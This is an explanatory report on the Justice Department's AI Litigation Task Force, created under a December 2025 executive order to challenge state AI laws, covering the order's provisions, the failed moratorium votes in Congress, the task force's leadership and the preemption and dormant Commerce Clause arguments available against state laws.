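# The Justice Department's AI Litigation Task Force and its challenge to state AI laws

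## State AI laws and how Washington can override them

The AI Litigation Task Force is a group within the US Department of Justice whose only job is to challenge state laws on artificial intelligence. Attorney General Pam Bondi created it by memo on January 9, 2026, to carry out Executive Order 14365, which President Donald Trump had signed on December 11, 2025. The order calls for a "minimally burdensome" national AI policy. Congress had twice declined in 2025 to stop states from regulating AI, and the order uses lawsuits and federal funding instead.

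### Why the states moved first

Congress has passed AI measures, but no general law on how companies may build or use the technology. Kraus (2026) points out in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* that most of the AI legislation Congress has passed since ChatGPT's release in late 2022 has been part of the annual defense bill. State legislators cite the lack of a general federal law as a reason to act themselves. Chelsea Canada, who follows technology policy at the National Conference of State Legislatures, told a 2025 meeting of state technology officials that inaction in Congress was a key driver of state bills, PYMNTS reported. She compared it with consumer data privacy, where many states took up their own laws because there was no federal standard.

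The number of state AI bills grew quickly. MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, a running count by a firm that tracks state bills for clients, shows fewer than 200 in 2023 and 635 in 2024, of which 99 became law. In 2025, legislators in all 50 states introduced 1,208 bills and enacted 145.

Other trackers get quite different totals for the same year. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026), by the director of New York University's Center on Technology Policy, reports that the center counted 159 laws in 2025 and another 109 by July 1, 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) looked only at bills that could affect private companies' AI work and found 210, about 20 of which passed. The totals differ mostly because the trackers define an AI law differently. MultiState's count includes study committees, budget items,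 self-driving cars and facial recognition.

Only some of the 145 laws set rules for AI companies. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy*, a year-end review, counts 144 laws and sorts them by what they require and of whom. It lists 67 laws on deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video), 28 that impose specific duties on private companies that build or use AI, 22 that bind only government bodies, and 27 that require nothing of anyone.

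### What the laws do

Colorado passed the best-known law on automated decisions in 2024. It originally required businesses that use "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differences in treatment or outcome between protected groups caused by the use of AI. MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) found that no comparable bill became law that year; Virginia's came closest, but the governor vetoed it. In 2026 Colorado's legislators significantly narrowed their law, as Brennen reports. Legislatures preferred narrower rules for particular decisions. Nebraska, for example, barred health insurance reviewers from refusing care as medically unnecessary based solely on an algorithm.

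A much smaller group of laws covers frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. California and New York passed laws in 2025 that require these companies to adopt safety frameworks, assess the most severe risks and report serious incidents to regulators. Illinois followed in 2026 with a law that also requires yearly outside audits. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) had examined such laws in these three states by October 2026.

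Among state AI rules, those on chatbots have spread fastest across party lines. In 2025, California and New York passed the first laws on companion chatbots, which people use for ongoing personal conversation. California's law requires operators to tell users they are talking to a machine when they might think otherwise, to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind minors every three hours to take a break. In the first half of 2026, by Brennen's count, six states under full Democratic control and eight under full Republican control passed laws of this kind.

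Deepfake laws are the most common state AI laws, and most target the person who makes or spreads the fake. A few apply to the companies that make the tools or run the websites. A 2025 Texas law gives AI apps and sites 72 hours to take down a sexual deepfake after a reasonable request.

Technology companies object more to the combined effect of these laws than to any single one. Jones (2026), writing for a trade association of technology and communications firms in *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*, complains that definitions, duties and enforcement standards differ from state to state and raise the cost of compliance. MultiState's figures suggest that the burden is narrower than the number of laws implies, since only about a fifth of the 2025 laws put specific duties on private developers or users of AI, and most of those cover a single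 industry or use. But a model developer that sells nationwide can't easily avoid California or New York, and a few broad laws there may matter more to it than many narrow ones elsewhere.

### Two failed attempts in Congress

House Republicans made the first attempt to override state AI laws in the spring of 2025, with a clause in H.R. 1, the tax and spending package called the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. The clause would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws that regulate AI. Supporters said this would end a confusing patchwork of laws and give Congress time to write its own (Hendrix and Lima-Strong, 2025, *US House Passes 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws*). The House passed the package early on May 22, 2025, by 215 votes to 214, with one member voting "present". The vote is a poor measure of support for the AI clause because it covered the whole package, including taxes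 and immigration.

Senate Republicans were trying to pass the clause through reconciliation, which lets a budget bill pass by simple majority. The Senate's Byrd Rule keeps provisions that are mainly about something other than the budget out of such bills, so Senator Ted Cruz of Texas turned the ban into a funding condition, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*. States would have had to pause their AI rules to stay eligible for additional money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, a $42.45 billion federal fund for internet access. The parliamentarian, who advises the Senate on its rules, accepted the change.

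Supporters said the condition applied only to $500 million in new funds. Democratic opponents read the text as also letting the Commerce Department claw back some of the existing $42.45 billion, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise* (2025).

Officials from both parties opposed the moratorium, including 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors. Arkansas Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders, Trump's press secretary in his first term, led the governors' letter, according to PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, which protects artists' voices and images from AI imitation, had already objected at a hearing in May. "Until we pass something that is federally preemptive, we can't call for a moratorium," she said, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation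 heads to US Senate*.

Blackburn and Cruz reached a compromise that would have cut the moratorium to five years and exempted certain state laws, but it fell apart during the overnight voting on the bill. Blackburn then joined Democrat Maria Cantwell and others in offering an amendment to remove the moratorium. According to the Senate Press Gallery's *Tuesday, July 1, 2025* (2025), a log of the day's business, the amendment passed at 4:24 a.m. by 99 votes to 1. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote against it, so Cruz voted to remove his own provision.

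The 99-1 vote shows that the moratorium had no defenders left once the compromise had collapsed, but not that 99 senators oppose a national rule. Cantwell welcomed the result partly because it left room for a new federal framework, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. The Senate passed the rest of the package later that day by 51 to 50, with Vice President J.D. Vance breaking the tie. The House agreed on July 3 by 218 to 214, and Trump signed it on July 4.

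The second attempt came in November, through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill that Congress treats as must-pass. Neither the House nor the Senate had included AI preemption in the version it passed. House Majority Leader Steve Scalise tried to add it during the final negotiations, and MacKenzie, in *Last-Minute AI Law Preemption May Sneak into the NDAA*, written for a group opposed to preemption, complained that nobody had published a text. Trump urged Congress on social media to put preemption in the defense bill or pass it in a separate one. The Congressional Progressive Caucus (2025), a bloc of left-wing Democrats, voted by a supermajority to oppose any preemption language, and several Republican lawmakers and governors also opposed it.

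On December 2, Scalise told reporters that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for the measure, but that he was still looking for another (Bloomberg Government, *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress*, 2025). The attempt to add it to the defense bill ended without a recorded vote. Trump signed the order on December 11.

### What can displace a state law

Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, valid federal law prevails over state law where the two conflict. This is called preemption, and *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes 2023), a primer for members of Congress, describes its forms. Congress can state in a statute that it overrides state law, and even without such a provision, a court may find that the statute does so by implication. In both cases, judges look for the purpose of Congress. Courts may find implied preemption because federal regulation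 is so thorough that it leaves states no room, as with nuclear safety, because nobody could obey both laws at once, or because the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve.

A federal agency's regulation can also displace state law if Congress gave the agency the power to issue it. Better Balance's *An Introduction to Federal Preemption* (2017) quotes the Supreme Court as saying that an agency "literally has no power to act" without that grant.

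Steptoe's *Executive Order on AI* explains that an executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch, not a statute or regulation. It cannot cancel a state law on its own. Orders that carry out powers Congress has expressly given the president have more legal weight, but the law firm Ropes & Gray finds no such power behind this order and concludes that it has no preemptive force by itself. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, made a similar point when Trump announced that the order was coming, writing that Congress could in theory preempt the states but an executive order could not, according to LAist's *Trump seeks to preempt state AI laws via an executive order*.

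Even when there is a good argument that federal law preempts a state AI law, the state law binds everyone it covers until a judge accepts that argument in a lawsuit. Ryan Thompson, a lawyer at Hogan Lovells who advises companies on AI rules, said in S&P Global's *Companies face compliance limbo as Trump administration targets state AI laws* (2026) that a company already following a state law should keep doing so until a district court issues an injunction. A legislature can also repeal, narrow or delay its own law. Colorado's legislature voted in 2025 to delay the start of its AI law to June 2026, and it narrowed the law in 2026.

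### How the Justice Department gets into court

The department may bring its own lawsuit against a state AI law or take part in someone else's. A company can argue preemption as a defense when a state tries to punish it, or sue the responsible state official in advance if it faces a credible threat of enforcement. One state can also try to sue another.

Filing its own suit is the department's largest commitment, because it must then prove its claims and accept the judgment if it loses. The United States sues the state or its officials and asks a judge to stop them from enforcing the law. The immunity that shields states from many private suits does not protect them from the federal government. Ropes & Gray lists recent examples from other fields, including suits against Texas and Iowa over immigration laws and against Missouri over a law declaring federal gun rules invalid. The department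 must still show standing, meaning a concrete injury to the United States that a court can remedy. Judges have usually been generous about this, but Ropes & Gray thinks they may look harder at an AI case because, by the order's own account, no national AI standard exists yet.

Intervention means joining an existing lawsuit as a party, with one's own claims. The department doesn't have to start the case, but it gives up some control because the original plaintiff has already chosen the court and the state law to challenge. Once it joins, the department has most of a plaintiff's powers, including asking for an order blocking the law and appealing if it loses. The judgment also binds it. If the original plaintiff settles or drops out, the department can continue only if it has its own standing.

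The department risks far less by filing a statement of interest, which gives a court the federal government's views without making the government a party. A federal statute allows the department to appear in any state or federal court to look after the interests of the United States, and the department routinely files such statements in preemption disputes. It does not need standing or have to prove a claim. The judge may adopt or ignore its reasoning, and the department has no right to appeal if the state wins.

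### Orders that come before a verdict

Lawsuits over statutes can take years, so challengers often ask a judge to block the law early in the case. A temporary restraining order can block it briefly, until the court holds a fuller hearing. If a federal judge issues the order without notice to the other side, it expires after at most 14 days unless the judge extends it or the other side agrees to a longer period.

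A preliminary injunction lasts much longer, blocking a law while the lawsuit against it proceeds. A judge grants one only after giving both sides a chance to argue. The challenger has to show that it will probably win and that waiting would cause it harm that no later ruling could repair. The judge also weighs the effect on the state and the public.

Neither order settles whether the law is valid. A judge who grants a preliminary injunction is predicting the outcome from an incomplete record, and the final judgment can still uphold the law. Such an order may also protect only the parties who asked for it, leaving the state free to enforce the law against everyone else.

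## December 2025 to January 2026: the executive order and the Justice Department memo

### The November draft

On November 18, 2025, Trump complained on social media that state overregulation was threatening investment in AI. The next day, a six-page draft executive order titled "Eliminating State Law Obstruction of National AI Policy" was circulating in Washington. Axios' *White House floats executive order to rein in state AI laws* (2025) described the draft from a copy, and Transformer's *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI* was the first report to publish the full text. A White House official told Axios that talk of possible orders was speculation until the White House announced one.

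The draft had the same basic plan as the order Trump signed three weeks later. The Justice Department would challenge state laws in court, and the Commerce Department would list objectionable laws and withhold broadband money from the states that had them. Two regulatory commissions would look for ways to override state rules, and White House staff would write a proposal for Congress. Axios also saw a summary showing that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, would take part in most of the agencies' work.

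The first legal ground the draft listed was that state laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. Transformer noticed that this closely resembled an argument the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had published in September. *Legal Issues Raised by the Proposed Executive Order on AI Preemption* (Bullock, 2025), a commentary for the research group LawAI, says a number of commentators had raised the same argument in the preceding months. The resemblance is therefore weak evidence that the firm had a hand in the order.

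Bullock thought Trump might sign the order as early as November 21. But the White House reportedly held it back while Congress debated adding preemption to the annual defense bill, according to *Draft Executive Order Seeks to Short-Circuit AI State Regulation*, a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring. The dates fit that account, since Trump signed the order nine days after Scalise gave up on adding preemption to the bill.

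*Rumored Trump EO*, a transcription of the draft on the web forum LessWrong, shows that the White House changed the text before the president signed it. The draft called California's law on frontier developers the product of a "purely speculative suspicion" that AI might cause a catastrophe. It also blamed such laws on unnamed advocates of "a fear-based regulatory capture strategy", meaning the use of public fear to get rules that favor certain companies. Neither passage is in the signed order. Two other changes matter more for the Task Force. The draft told it to challenge state AI laws, while the signed order limits it to laws "inconsistent with" the president's AI policy. The signed order also adds a list of exceptions, including child safety.

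### Purpose and policy

Trump set out his objections to state regulation in the first of the nine sections of the executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). He wrote that separate rules in 50 states make compliance harder, especially for start-ups. He also wrote that state laws increasingly force companies to build ideological bias into their models, and that some regulate conduct beyond the state's borders.

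His only example was Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, which he said might force AI models to produce false results to avoid different outcomes for protected groups. The worry seems to be that a company whose accurate model gives different results for different groups may have to make it less accurate to comply. This was a prediction, because the law had not yet taken effect in December 2025.

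Colorado is the only state the final order mentions, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out. But the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a fact sheet issued the same day, accuses both Colorado and California of considering rules that would make AI companies censor outputs and insert "left-wing ideology". It also repeats, almost word for word, a complaint from the draft that the most restrictive states should not be able to dictate national policy.

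Trump then called for working with Congress on a national standard that would forbid conflicting state laws. He added that the standard should protect children, prevent censorship, respect copyright and safeguard communities. Until such a standard exists, he wrote, his administration had to act against "the most onerous and excessive" state laws, which implies that the lawsuits are a temporary measure.

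Section 2, a single sentence, makes it US policy to "sustain and enhance the United States' global AI dominance" through a minimally burdensome national framework. This policy is the test for which state laws the Task Force should challenge and which the Commerce Department should list. But the order doesn't define "minimally burdensome", "onerous" or "State AI law", so officials applying it are as free to choose a definition as the organizations that count state AI laws. They could limit the policy to a few broad laws like Colorado's, or apply it to almost any rule that costs an AI company money.

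### The Task Force and the Commerce evaluation

Section 3 gave the attorney general 30 days to create the Task Force, "whose sole responsibility shall be to challenge State AI laws" that are inconsistent with the order's policy. This standard determines which laws the Task Force should look at, but a court cannot strike down a law merely because it is inconsistent with the policy. The department's lawyers still need a separate legal ground for challenging each law.

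The order mentions two such arguments, that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce and that existing federal regulations preempt it. The Task Force can also challenge any law that is "otherwise unlawful in the Attorney General's judgment". Bullock pointed out that the same words in the draft would let it use any other legal theory the department can find. The order also doesn't specify how to "challenge" a law. The department can sue the state or intervene in a company's lawsuit, and filing a statement of interest that attacks the law would arguably count too.

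The Task Force must consult four White House officials "from time to time" about state laws that deserve a challenge. They are the special adviser for AI and crypto, the president's assistant for science and technology, the president's assistant for economic policy, and the White House counsel. The order gives none of them a veto and does not require the attorney general to sue when one of them asks.

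Section 4 gave the secretary of commerce 90 days to consult the same four officials and publish an evaluation of existing state AI laws (the Commerce evaluation). It had to identify onerous laws that conflict with the policy, along with laws to refer to the Task Force. These are separate groups in the order, so the secretary could call a law onerous without recommending a lawsuit against it.

The secretary had some discretion about which laws to include, but two kinds were mandatory. The first is laws that require AI models to alter "truthful outputs", which is how Trump had described the risk in Colorado's law. The second is laws that may force AI developers or users to disclose information in a way that violates the First Amendment or another part of the Constitution. California's and New York's laws on frontier developers impose reporting duties, so they were plausible candidates for the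 second group, though the order mentions neither. The signed order also lets the secretary identify state laws that promote innovation, an option missing from the draft.

The Task Force didn't have to wait for the Commerce Department's evaluation. Section 3 includes the laws Commerce identifies only as examples of what the Task Force may challenge, and only "if appropriate". The Justice Department could therefore sue over a law that was not on Commerce's list, or choose not to challenge one that was.

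### Federal money and the two commissions

Section 5 used federal funding as a second form of pressure. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to issue a notice on who could receive the remaining money in BEAD, the broadband program that Cruz had tried to use in the Senate. As far as federal law allowed, states whose AI laws Commerce listed as onerous would be ineligible for "non-deployment funds", the money states had planned to spend on something other than building broadband networks. Bullock put these funds at more than $21 billion, about half the program.

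A second paragraph of the section covers discretionary grants, which agencies have some freedom to award or refuse. It requires every agency to determine whether it may make these grants conditional on a state's AI laws. A state that already has a conflicting law could stay eligible by signing a binding agreement not to enforce that law while the grant runs. Agencies only had to study whether they could set such a condition, whereas the Commerce Department had to set one for broadband funding.

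Under the grant paragraph, the laws that can put a grant at risk include those the Task Force has "challenged pursuant to section 3". If an agency adopted such a condition, a state could lose money as soon as the Justice Department filed a complaint, even if a judge later upheld the law. Bullock thought the draft's funding section had more potential to affect state legislation than any other part, because the threat of losing grants could lead some states to give up on AI bills. He expected the threat to work better on conservative states with small budgets than on California or New York.

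Sections 6 and 7 of the order are about federal agencies that might create new grounds for preemption. Section 6 requires the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and telecommunications, to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models. The standard would override conflicting state laws. Bullock doubted that Congress had given the FCC the power to adopt one.

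The order gave the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, a more specific instruction. Its chairman had 90 days to issue a policy statement on how the federal ban on deceptive business practices applies to AI models, including when that ban preempts state laws that require changes to truthful outputs. This wording presupposes that the ban preempts at least some of those laws. The reasoning seems to be that an AI company would deceive its customers if a state made it alter accurate answers, so it could not obey both the state and the federal ban. Bullock wrote that he knew of no earlier use of this argument against state discrimination laws, and that a policy statement generally can't preempt anything by itself. The Task Force could still cite the statement in court.

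### The recommendation to Congress and the deadlines

Section 8 required Sacks, as special adviser for AI and crypto, and the president's science adviser to write a joint recommendation for a federal law that would preempt conflicting state AI laws, but it set no deadline. The draft had assigned the task to Sacks and the White House's head of legislative affairs. Trump unveiled a legislative framework in March 2026, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026).

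The last section is mostly standard wording for executive orders. Under section 9(c), the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the United States, so states and companies can't sue because an official missed one of the deadlines below. Enforcement is left to the president, who can press his appointees to meet them.

| Section | Task | Who is responsible | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
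| 3 | Create the Task Force | Attorney general | January 10, 2026 |
| 4 | Publish the Commerce evaluation | Secretary of commerce | March 11, 2026 |
| 5(a) | Issue the notice on BEAD funds | Secretary of commerce | March 11, 2026 |
| 5(b) | Review discretionary grants | All agencies | None |
| 6 | Open a proceeding on a disclosure standard | FCC chairman | 90 days after the Commerce evaluation identifies the laws |
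| 7 | Issue a policy statement on deceptive practices | FTC chairman | March 11, 2026 |
| 8 | Recommend a federal law | Special adviser for AI and crypto; science adviser | None |

The FCC's deadline would have been June 9, 2026, if the Commerce Department had published its evaluation on the last permitted day. Any delay in the evaluation would delay the FCC's deadline too. The BEAD condition also depends on the evaluation, because it applies to states whose laws the evaluation identifies. The Task Force is the only part of the order that could start pressuring particular states without the evaluation.

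### Whether the exceptions limit the lawsuits

The exceptions in section 8(b) cover state laws on child safety, computing and data center infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), a state government's own purchase and use of AI, and "other topics as shall be determined". Some early summaries read these exceptions as a general promise. The law firm ZwillGen (2025), for example, wrote that the order explicitly exempts child safety protections from "federal preemption efforts".

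The text is narrower than that, because the sentence introducing the list limits only what the "legislative recommendation called for in subsection (a)" may propose. Section 3, on the Task Force, has no exceptions, and neither do the sections on the Commerce evaluation, federal funding or the FTC. Section 1 mentions protecting children, but only in describing the future national standard. The law firm Jenner & Block's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws* likewise finds no explicit promise that the attorney general will leave child safety or copyright laws alone. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI … What Does it Mean?*, written by a group that campaigns against pornography, warned the group's supporters that the exception does not cover the Task Force or the withholding of funds.

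The exceptions in section 8(b) do not apply to the Task Force, so the Justice Department can challenge a state's child safety law without violating the order. The state could not get the case dismissed by citing section 8(b). Even if the exceptions did apply, section 9(c) would stop a state from enforcing them in court. The exceptions also cover only "otherwise lawful" state laws, and the department would sue only if it believed the law was unlawful.

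The best argument that the exceptions matter anyway concerns how officials were likely to behave. Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Well, At Least the Anti-States' Rights AI EO Spares AI-CSAM Laws*, accepted that section 8(b) formally limits only the recommendation, but predicted that the Task Force would treat it as a guide to the administration's policy and leave alone the dozens of state laws against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Most of these laws punish the person who makes or shares an image, so they place little burden on AI companies, and federal law already bans much of the same conduct. Suing to block them would also be politically disastrous. She added that a small staff could not challenge every state AI law and would need some way to choose which ones to challenge.

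Pfefferkorn expected the same restraint toward state rules on how chatbots treat children. This part of her prediction is less certain, because chatbot laws put duties directly on AI companies and can restrict what a model tells a user. She acknowledged that a law keeping true but dangerous information from minors would technically count as altering truthful outputs. She also noted that some newer laws on sexual images target the companies behind "nudifier" apps, which make fake nude pictures of real people, as well as the users. Later in 2026, the Justice Department made a filing against a Minnesota law of that kind.

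States could reasonably guess from section 8(b) that challenging child safety laws was a low priority for federal lawyers, but they could not rely on that guess when planning a budget or defending a law. The section's exceptions also do not bind private companies, which can still sue over any state law that harms them.

### The memo of January 9, 2026

Bondi created the Task Force on January 9, 2026, one day before the deadline, with a one-page memo to all Justice Department employees titled *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026). CBS News reported on it the same day in *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*.

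Much of the memo quotes the order. Bondi repeated Trump's complaint about 50 regulatory regimes and his policy of AI dominance, and used his words to define the Task Force's "sole responsibility". The new material covers the Task Force's membership. The attorney general, or someone she designates, is the chair. The vice chair is the associate attorney general, the department's third-ranking official, who supervises most of its civil litigation.

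The other members come from the offices of the deputy attorney general, the associate attorney general and the solicitor general, and from the Civil Division, which handles much of the government's civil litigation. The solicitor general represents the government at the Supreme Court and decides which lower-court losses to appeal. Including that office from the start suggests that the department expected some of these cases to go beyond a trial court. Bondi didn't include the Civil Rights Division, although the one state law that the order criticizes is about discrimination. She kept the power to add other parts of the department.

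Her list of legal grounds is slightly shorter than Trump's. She quoted the order's passage on interstate commerce, existing federal regulations and laws that are "otherwise unlawful", but stopped before "in the Attorney General's judgment". She also left out the reference to laws that the Commerce Department identifies and the word "including", which makes the order's grounds a list of examples.

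These cuts probably make no practical difference. The order's phrase about the attorney general's judgment establishes who in the government decides whether a law looks unlawful enough to challenge. The memo hardly needed to repeat it, because the attorney general also runs the department and chairs the Task Force. The phrase has no effect in court either, because judges decide for themselves whether a state law is valid. "Otherwise unlawful" is broad enough to cover any legal argument, with or without the word "including", and the order still allowed the Task Force to use the Commerce evaluation.

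In the memo, Bondi did not say how many people would staff the Task Force or whether any of them would work on it full time, and she assigned it no budget. The executive order provides no money for it either. It makes everything subject to available funds, and the only cost it assigns is that of publishing the order. Since the members represent existing offices, the Task Force was probably a way to coordinate lawyers the department already had, at least at first.

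Bondi also gave no criteria for choosing cases. The order required the Commerce Department to identify two kinds of law, but the Task Force had only the general policy in section 2 to guide it. Bondi did not specify in the memo whether it should begin with the most expensive laws, the ones most vulnerable in court, or the ones in states whose leaders oppose the president. Nor did she specify whether the department should bring its own suits or wait for companies to sue and then join them.

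The memo also doesn't require the Task Force to report to the public or to Congress. The Department of Justice's *Select Publications*, a list of documents from the attorney general's office, shows no other item with the Task Force in its title between January 9 and August 2, 2026. The list is selective, so the department may have published others. Without regular reports, people outside the department have to judge the Task Force mainly by court filings. Unless a filing or an announcement mentions the Task Force, they can't easily tell whether it was behind a case or whether other department lawyers would have taken it up anyway.

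### Who has held the posts

Trump fired Bondi in April 2026, three months after she signed the memo, and Todd Blanche became acting attorney general, according to PBS News' *Todd Blanche narrowly confirmed as Trump's attorney general in overnight vote*. Blanche, once Trump's personal lawyer, had been deputy attorney general, so his office had been part of the Task Force from the beginning. Trump formally nominated him on June 8 (The Washington Times, 2026). The Senate confirmed him 50 to 49 on August 8, with two Republicans voting against him (Axios, *Senate confirms Todd Blanche as attorney general*, 2026).

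The memo makes whoever is attorney general chair of the task force, so Blanche inherited the role from Bondi. Like her, he can assign it to a designee.

Stanley Woodward, the Task Force's vice chair, became associate attorney general in October 2025, according to his biography at the Federalist Society, a conservative legal group, and he still held the post in June 2026. That month Blanche also put him in charge of the department's antitrust division, Rajan (2026) reported for Reuters, citing the news service MLex. He took on this role in addition to the civil litigation he already supervised.

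Sacks, the official most closely associated with the order, announced on March 26, 2026, that he was stepping down as White House AI and crypto adviser, Reuters reported. He had been a special government employee, a status that limited him to 130 days of work, and an administration official confirmed to The Daily Signal that his term was over. He became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel of outside experts, with Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser. Kratsios is one of the four officials the Task Force must consult. It no longer has to consult Sacks, because the order attaches that role to his old post, but the department can still ask his opinion informally.

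Trump went about six months without naming a new AI czar, the press's term for the president's chief adviser on AI. The Information's *White House Moves to Fill 'Void' on AI and Cyber Policy* reports that Susie Wiles coordinated AI policy among the departments for eight months while she was Trump's chief of staff. The order's list of officials to consult does not include the chief of staff. *Trump wants an "AI Force" to fight "doomers"* (Curi, 2026) reports that Trump called for an "AI Force" in September 2026, and that officials and executives began competing for the czar's job.

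On October 4, Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as the new AI czar (Duster, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*, NPR). Clayton was to lead the Super Intelligence Force, a new White House group that coordinates the government's dealings with AI. The executive order requires the Task Force to consult the "Special Advisor for AI and Crypto", so it must consult Clayton only if his new job includes that title.

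In November 2026 the Justice Department set up another AI task force, which is easy to confuse with the one Bondi created. It coordinates the department's criminal and civil enforcement in cases involving AI and is its main link to Clayton's group, according to *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026).

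## The legal arguments available against state AI laws

The order names only two of the legal grounds open to the Task Force, interstate commerce and preemption by existing federal regulations. *The Coming AI Preemption War*, a warning to AI companies from the law firm Manatt, adds free speech, which the order mentions only in its instructions for the Commerce Department's evaluation. In April 2026 the Justice Department used another ground, equal protection, when it asked to join a lawsuit against Colorado's law, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

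### The dormant Commerce Clause

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states. Judges have long read this power as a limit on the states, even where Congress has passed no law. This rule, known as the dormant Commerce Clause, bars states from discriminating against interstate commerce or unduly burdening it.

Courts usually strike down a state law that favors local businesses over out-of-state competitors. To save such a law, the state must show that it is narrowly tailored to a legitimate local purpose and that no neutral rule would serve that purpose, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Narrows Dormant Commerce Clause and Upholds State Animal Welfare Law* (2023). The Task Force would have a strong case against a state that regulated outside AI developers and exempted its own. But Perault and Ramaswamy acknowledge in *The Commerce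 Clause in the Age of AI* (2025) that few recent AI proposals explicitly discriminate in this way. They wrote for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that makes an argument similar to the order's and has a financial interest in lighter regulation of AI start-ups.

A law that treats everyone alike can still fail under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970) if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. In that case, the Supreme Court ruled against Arizona for requiring cantaloupes grown in the state to be packed there, a rule whose only aim was to help the state's growers. Bullock (2025) points out in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* that the Court distinguished Arizona's rule from safety laws, an area where it had long accepted local regulation. States will describe most of their AI laws as safety or consumer protection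 measures.

### What the pork case changed

The Supreme Court made both kinds of challenge to neutral laws harder in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). Two farm groups had sued over a California law that banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very tight confinement, wherever the farm was. California imports most of its pork, so farmers elsewhere would pay most of the cost.

They first argued that a state may not pass a law whose practical effect is to control business outside its borders. Some language in earlier cases supported this, but all nine justices refused to treat it as a separate rule against laws that treat in-state and out-of-state businesses alike. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that many, perhaps most, state laws influence behavior elsewhere. He read the earlier cases as concerning states that deliberately disadvantaged outside competitors.

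The farm groups also argued that the law failed the *Pike* test. They lost 5–4, and the justices in the majority disagreed about why the claim failed.

| Justices | Did the farm groups plausibly allege a substantial burden? | Could a court weigh that burden against the law's benefits? | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorsuch, Thomas | No | No | Uphold the law |
| Barrett | Yes | No | Uphold the law |
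| Sotomayor, Kagan | No | Yes | Uphold the law |
| Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Yes | Yes | Send the case back for weighing |

Five justices therefore thought the law might impose a substantial burden, and six thought courts could weigh such a burden against a law's benefits. The law survived because Justice Amy Coney Barrett saw the burden but didn't think a judge could compare farmers' costs with Californians' moral objection to cruelty. Someone challenging an AI law might persuade a judge who shares her view by showing that the law's costs and benefits can both be measured. That would be difficult for a law meant to prevent rare disasters, because nobody has a reliable estimate of how many it prevents.

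Commentators disagree about how much of *Pike* is left. The Congressional Research Service expects that challengers will now have to allege discrimination before a court will weigh a law's burdens against its benefits. *The Relevance of Ross to Geolocation and the Dormant Commerce Clause*, by law professors Goldsmith and Volokh, sees more room for challenges to nondiscriminatory laws, because most of the justices refused to limit the test to discriminatory ones. When no single explanation has a majority, lower courts follow the narrowest one that supports the result, which Goldsmith and Volokh identify as the view of the four justices who saw no substantial burden. On that view, a company cannot win merely by showing that a law makes its preferred way of doing business more expensive. The Court said much the same in 1978, when it let Maryland ban oil producers from running gas stations.

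### The commerce argument applied to AI

The best federal argument is that AI companies lack the choices that pork producers had. A producer could change all its farms, keep a separate supply for California, or stop selling there. An AI developer typically trains one model for the whole country, and other companies may build products on it.

Perault and Ramaswamy apply this to New York's bill on frontier developers, as it stood before the governor signed it. They say a developer in another state could be liable because someone else used its model in New York, even if the developer had forbidden that use. The problem is worst for open-source models, which anyone can download. R Street Institute's *Congress Should Lead on AI Policy, Not the States* likewise argues that AI is more closely tied to interstate commerce than pork is.

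Some courts still strike down state laws because they reach outside the state. Perault and Ramaswamy cite a 2025 ruling in which the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota, threw out a Minnesota law on insulin prices. The law controlled what drug manufacturers charged wholesalers, even in sales outside the state, if a Minnesotan eventually bought the insulin. The ruling would help the Task Force against a state that tried to control AI sales elsewhere, but it is less useful against a law that requires a company to publish information if it wants to do business in the state.

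States can answer that online services know roughly where their users are. In 1997 a federal judge in New York struck down a state ban on certain sexual material online, assuming that a website could not treat New Yorkers differently from anyone else. Goldsmith and Volokh point out that websites now routinely treat users differently by location for advertising and legal compliance. In 2014 the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California and other western states, rejected a similar challenge to a California rule on closed captions because CNN could limit the captions to viewers in that state.

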